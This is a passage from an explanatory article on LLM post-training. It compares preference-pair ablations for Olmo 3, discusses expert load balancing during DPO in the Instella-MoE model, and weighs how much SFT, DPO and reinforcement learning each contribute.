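| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 |
| New judge and generators | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 |
| Same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 |

The newer judge and generators brought no gain on average. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the new generators were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They restored the contrast by drawing two of the four responses to each prompt from weaker models and using the lowest-rated response as the rejected one. Together these steps added two points.

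The average combines a 12-point gain on AlpacaEval with drops in most of the other scores. The gain came from the new judge and generators, before the team widened the gap. This is roughly what Pan and colleagues' experiments would predict, since better "chosen" responses helped mainly on chat benchmarks scored by a judge. But the team also used GPT-4.1 as the judge for AlpacaEval, so some of the gain may reflect preferences common to the training labels and the test.

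Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best result. About two-thirds of the advantage over the Qwen3 pairs alone comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Without that test, the combined set leads by about one point.

Choosing the subjects of the preference prompts was harder than choosing them for SFT. Increasing the share of code prompts lowered the HumanEval+ score from 68.5 to 51.7. Leaving out code prompts lowered it by only 2.6 points, while leaving out instruction-following prompts lowered it by 20. The score on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test, rose slightly in all three runs, so the model probably hadn't become worse at programming. It may have presented its code in a way that HumanEval+ doesn't accept. The team built nine mixes by hand and kept the one that scored best, which beat a nearly uniform sample. They also limited WildChat to 35% of the uniform sample,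 a decision they attributed to a month of reading its prompts.

More pairs didn't always help. With the Qwen3 pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores kept rising beyond that. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs together with the learning rate.

In both kinds of pairs, the chosen response also tended to be longer than the rejected one, and in a fifth of them it was longer by more than about 550 tokens. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics, where long answers help, but in informal trials the developers almost always preferred the model with shorter answers. That model also scored higher after reinforcement learning than the version trained without the limit. The developers suggest that a concise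 model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens it may write during that stage.

### The same pairs in a different architecture

A preference set that works for one model can fail with another for reasons unrelated to the set's content. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the chipmaker AMD trained on Olmo 3's 150,000 Think pairs. At first, DPO lowered the model's accuracy on benchmarks. The same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

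In most layers of Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to six of 64 small networks called experts. During training, a balancing mechanism adjusts the router so that no expert gets too many tokens. The developers had set the strength of this mechanism for pretraining, but DPO uses a learning rate thousands of times lower. They suspected that the adjustments were overwhelming what the model learned from the preference pairs.

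Their measurements support this. With balancing on, 54% of tokens had a different first-choice expert after DPO, and a token kept on average only three or four of its six experts. With balancing off, 5% of tokens changed their first choice, and nearly all tokens kept the same six experts. Liu and colleagues report that with this setting, DPO improved helpfulness and response quality without harming reasoning. A team that had tried DPO only with balancing on could easily have blamed the preference pairs instead of the balancing.

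The report also describes a fair test of data selection. The developers first trained on about 2.9 million demonstrations, most of them from Olmo 3's Think set, then on another 512,000 from the same pool. For this second set, they selected math and code examples to target the model's mistakes and drew the rest at random. To find these mistakes, they gave the model questions with known answers, and an LLM judge described each mistake and the kind of training data that might correct it. A larger model turned these descriptions into search queries, and the team retrieved the examples closest to each query.

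Training on the selected set gave an average score of 74.4 across 11 tests, compared with 72.9 for a random set of the same size (512,000 examples) from the same pool. Many papers on selection lack such a closely matched baseline, but each result here comes from one run. The largest gain was 4.8 points on IFEval, which tests neither mathematics nor code, so it is doubtful that the gains came only from correcting the mistakes the judge had described. The next largest gains, 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and 3.2 on LiveCodeBench, were in the subjects the method targeted.

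### SFT and DPO before reinforcement learning

In these recipes, SFT and DPO prepare a model for reinforcement learning, the last stage. Llama 2 learned from reward model scores in that stage. The newer models rely heavily on rewards from programs that check the model's output, such as whether a final answer is right or code passes its tests.

| Model | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Prompts for reinforcement learning |
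|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2.27 million | 150,000 | 105,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 2.15 million, after Think's SFT | 260,000 | 172,000 |
| Instella-MoE | 2.9 million, then 512,000 selected | 150,000 | 30,000 |

The stage in the last column can be large despite its low numbers, because the model writes many responses to each prompt. For Olmo 3, generating those responses took up to 14 times as much computation as the training itself.

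Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO is still worth using. Their 7B Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three, with DPO second. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, but after reinforcement learning, the model trained with DPO scored higher than the one without it on eight of the ten tests and was at most half a point behind on the other two.

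How much each stage contributes depends on what the demonstrations contain. The 32B Think model, whose demonstrations include long reasoning, scored 66.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT and 78.1 at the end of training. The 32B Instruct model scored 8.2 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 at the end. Most of the Instruct model's final score came from reinforcement learning, which may have taught it to solve these problems or only brought out an ability it already had.

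At this stage, developers choose prompts instead of responses. For the 7B Think model, the team sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts that the model answered correctly six or more times, since it had little left to learn from them.

Instella-MoE's developers limited reinforcement learning to instruction following because the model was already strong in mathematics after DPO. They then used distillation to combine the DPO version with the version trained by reinforcement learning. The final model generated its own responses, and the reinforcement learning version scored those to instruction prompts token by token. The DPO version scored all the others, which kept the final model from losing its other skills.

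These proportions come from fully open models of modest size. As Liu and colleagues note, the developers of the leading proprietary models keep their training data and methods private, so their balance between the stages may be quite different.

### How 27,540 and two million can both be enough

Meta and Olmo 3's developers both filtered their data before deciding how much to use, though Meta rejected millions of examples and Olmo 3's developers kept two million. In 2023, Meta got better demonstrations by paying people to write them, which limits how many a team can afford. By 2025, models could write long solutions, and programs could check many of them. A developer can run such a check on a million examples almost as easily as on a thousand.

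A small model can filter responses that no program can check. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the developers of a Portuguese model had an LLM rate 500,000 examples, then trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to reproduce the ratings. One gives a score from 1 to 5, and the other also gives a reason, which makes its decisions easier to audit. Both will inherit any bias in the original ratings. They also read at most 6,032 tokens, too few for many of the long solutions in current reasoning data.

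The two teams also wanted different things from their demonstrations. Meta wanted good dialogue, and its annotators' answers were no longer clearly better than the model's. Olmo 3's developers wanted mathematics, code, science, safety, several languages and more, and used reasoning from models stronger than their own. In their mixing experiments, examples of one skill did little for the others and sometimes harmed them, so one small set would not have covered everything they wanted.

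Olmo 3 Think's set of two million examples combines much smaller sets for different skills. It includes 752,997 examples of mathematics, 98,597 in various languages, 4,981 of working with tables and 290 that teach the model who made it. The last group is smaller than LIMA and has a similarly narrow purpose.

Olmo 3 may not have needed two million examples. The team found that 100,000 reasoning examples alone made a strong baseline on the main reasoning tests. Training the same model on a random tenth of the final set, with the same number of updates, would show how much the rest contributed to each skill. If math performance held up but rarer skills got worse, a developer could cut the repeated math solutions and keep all the data from the small sources.
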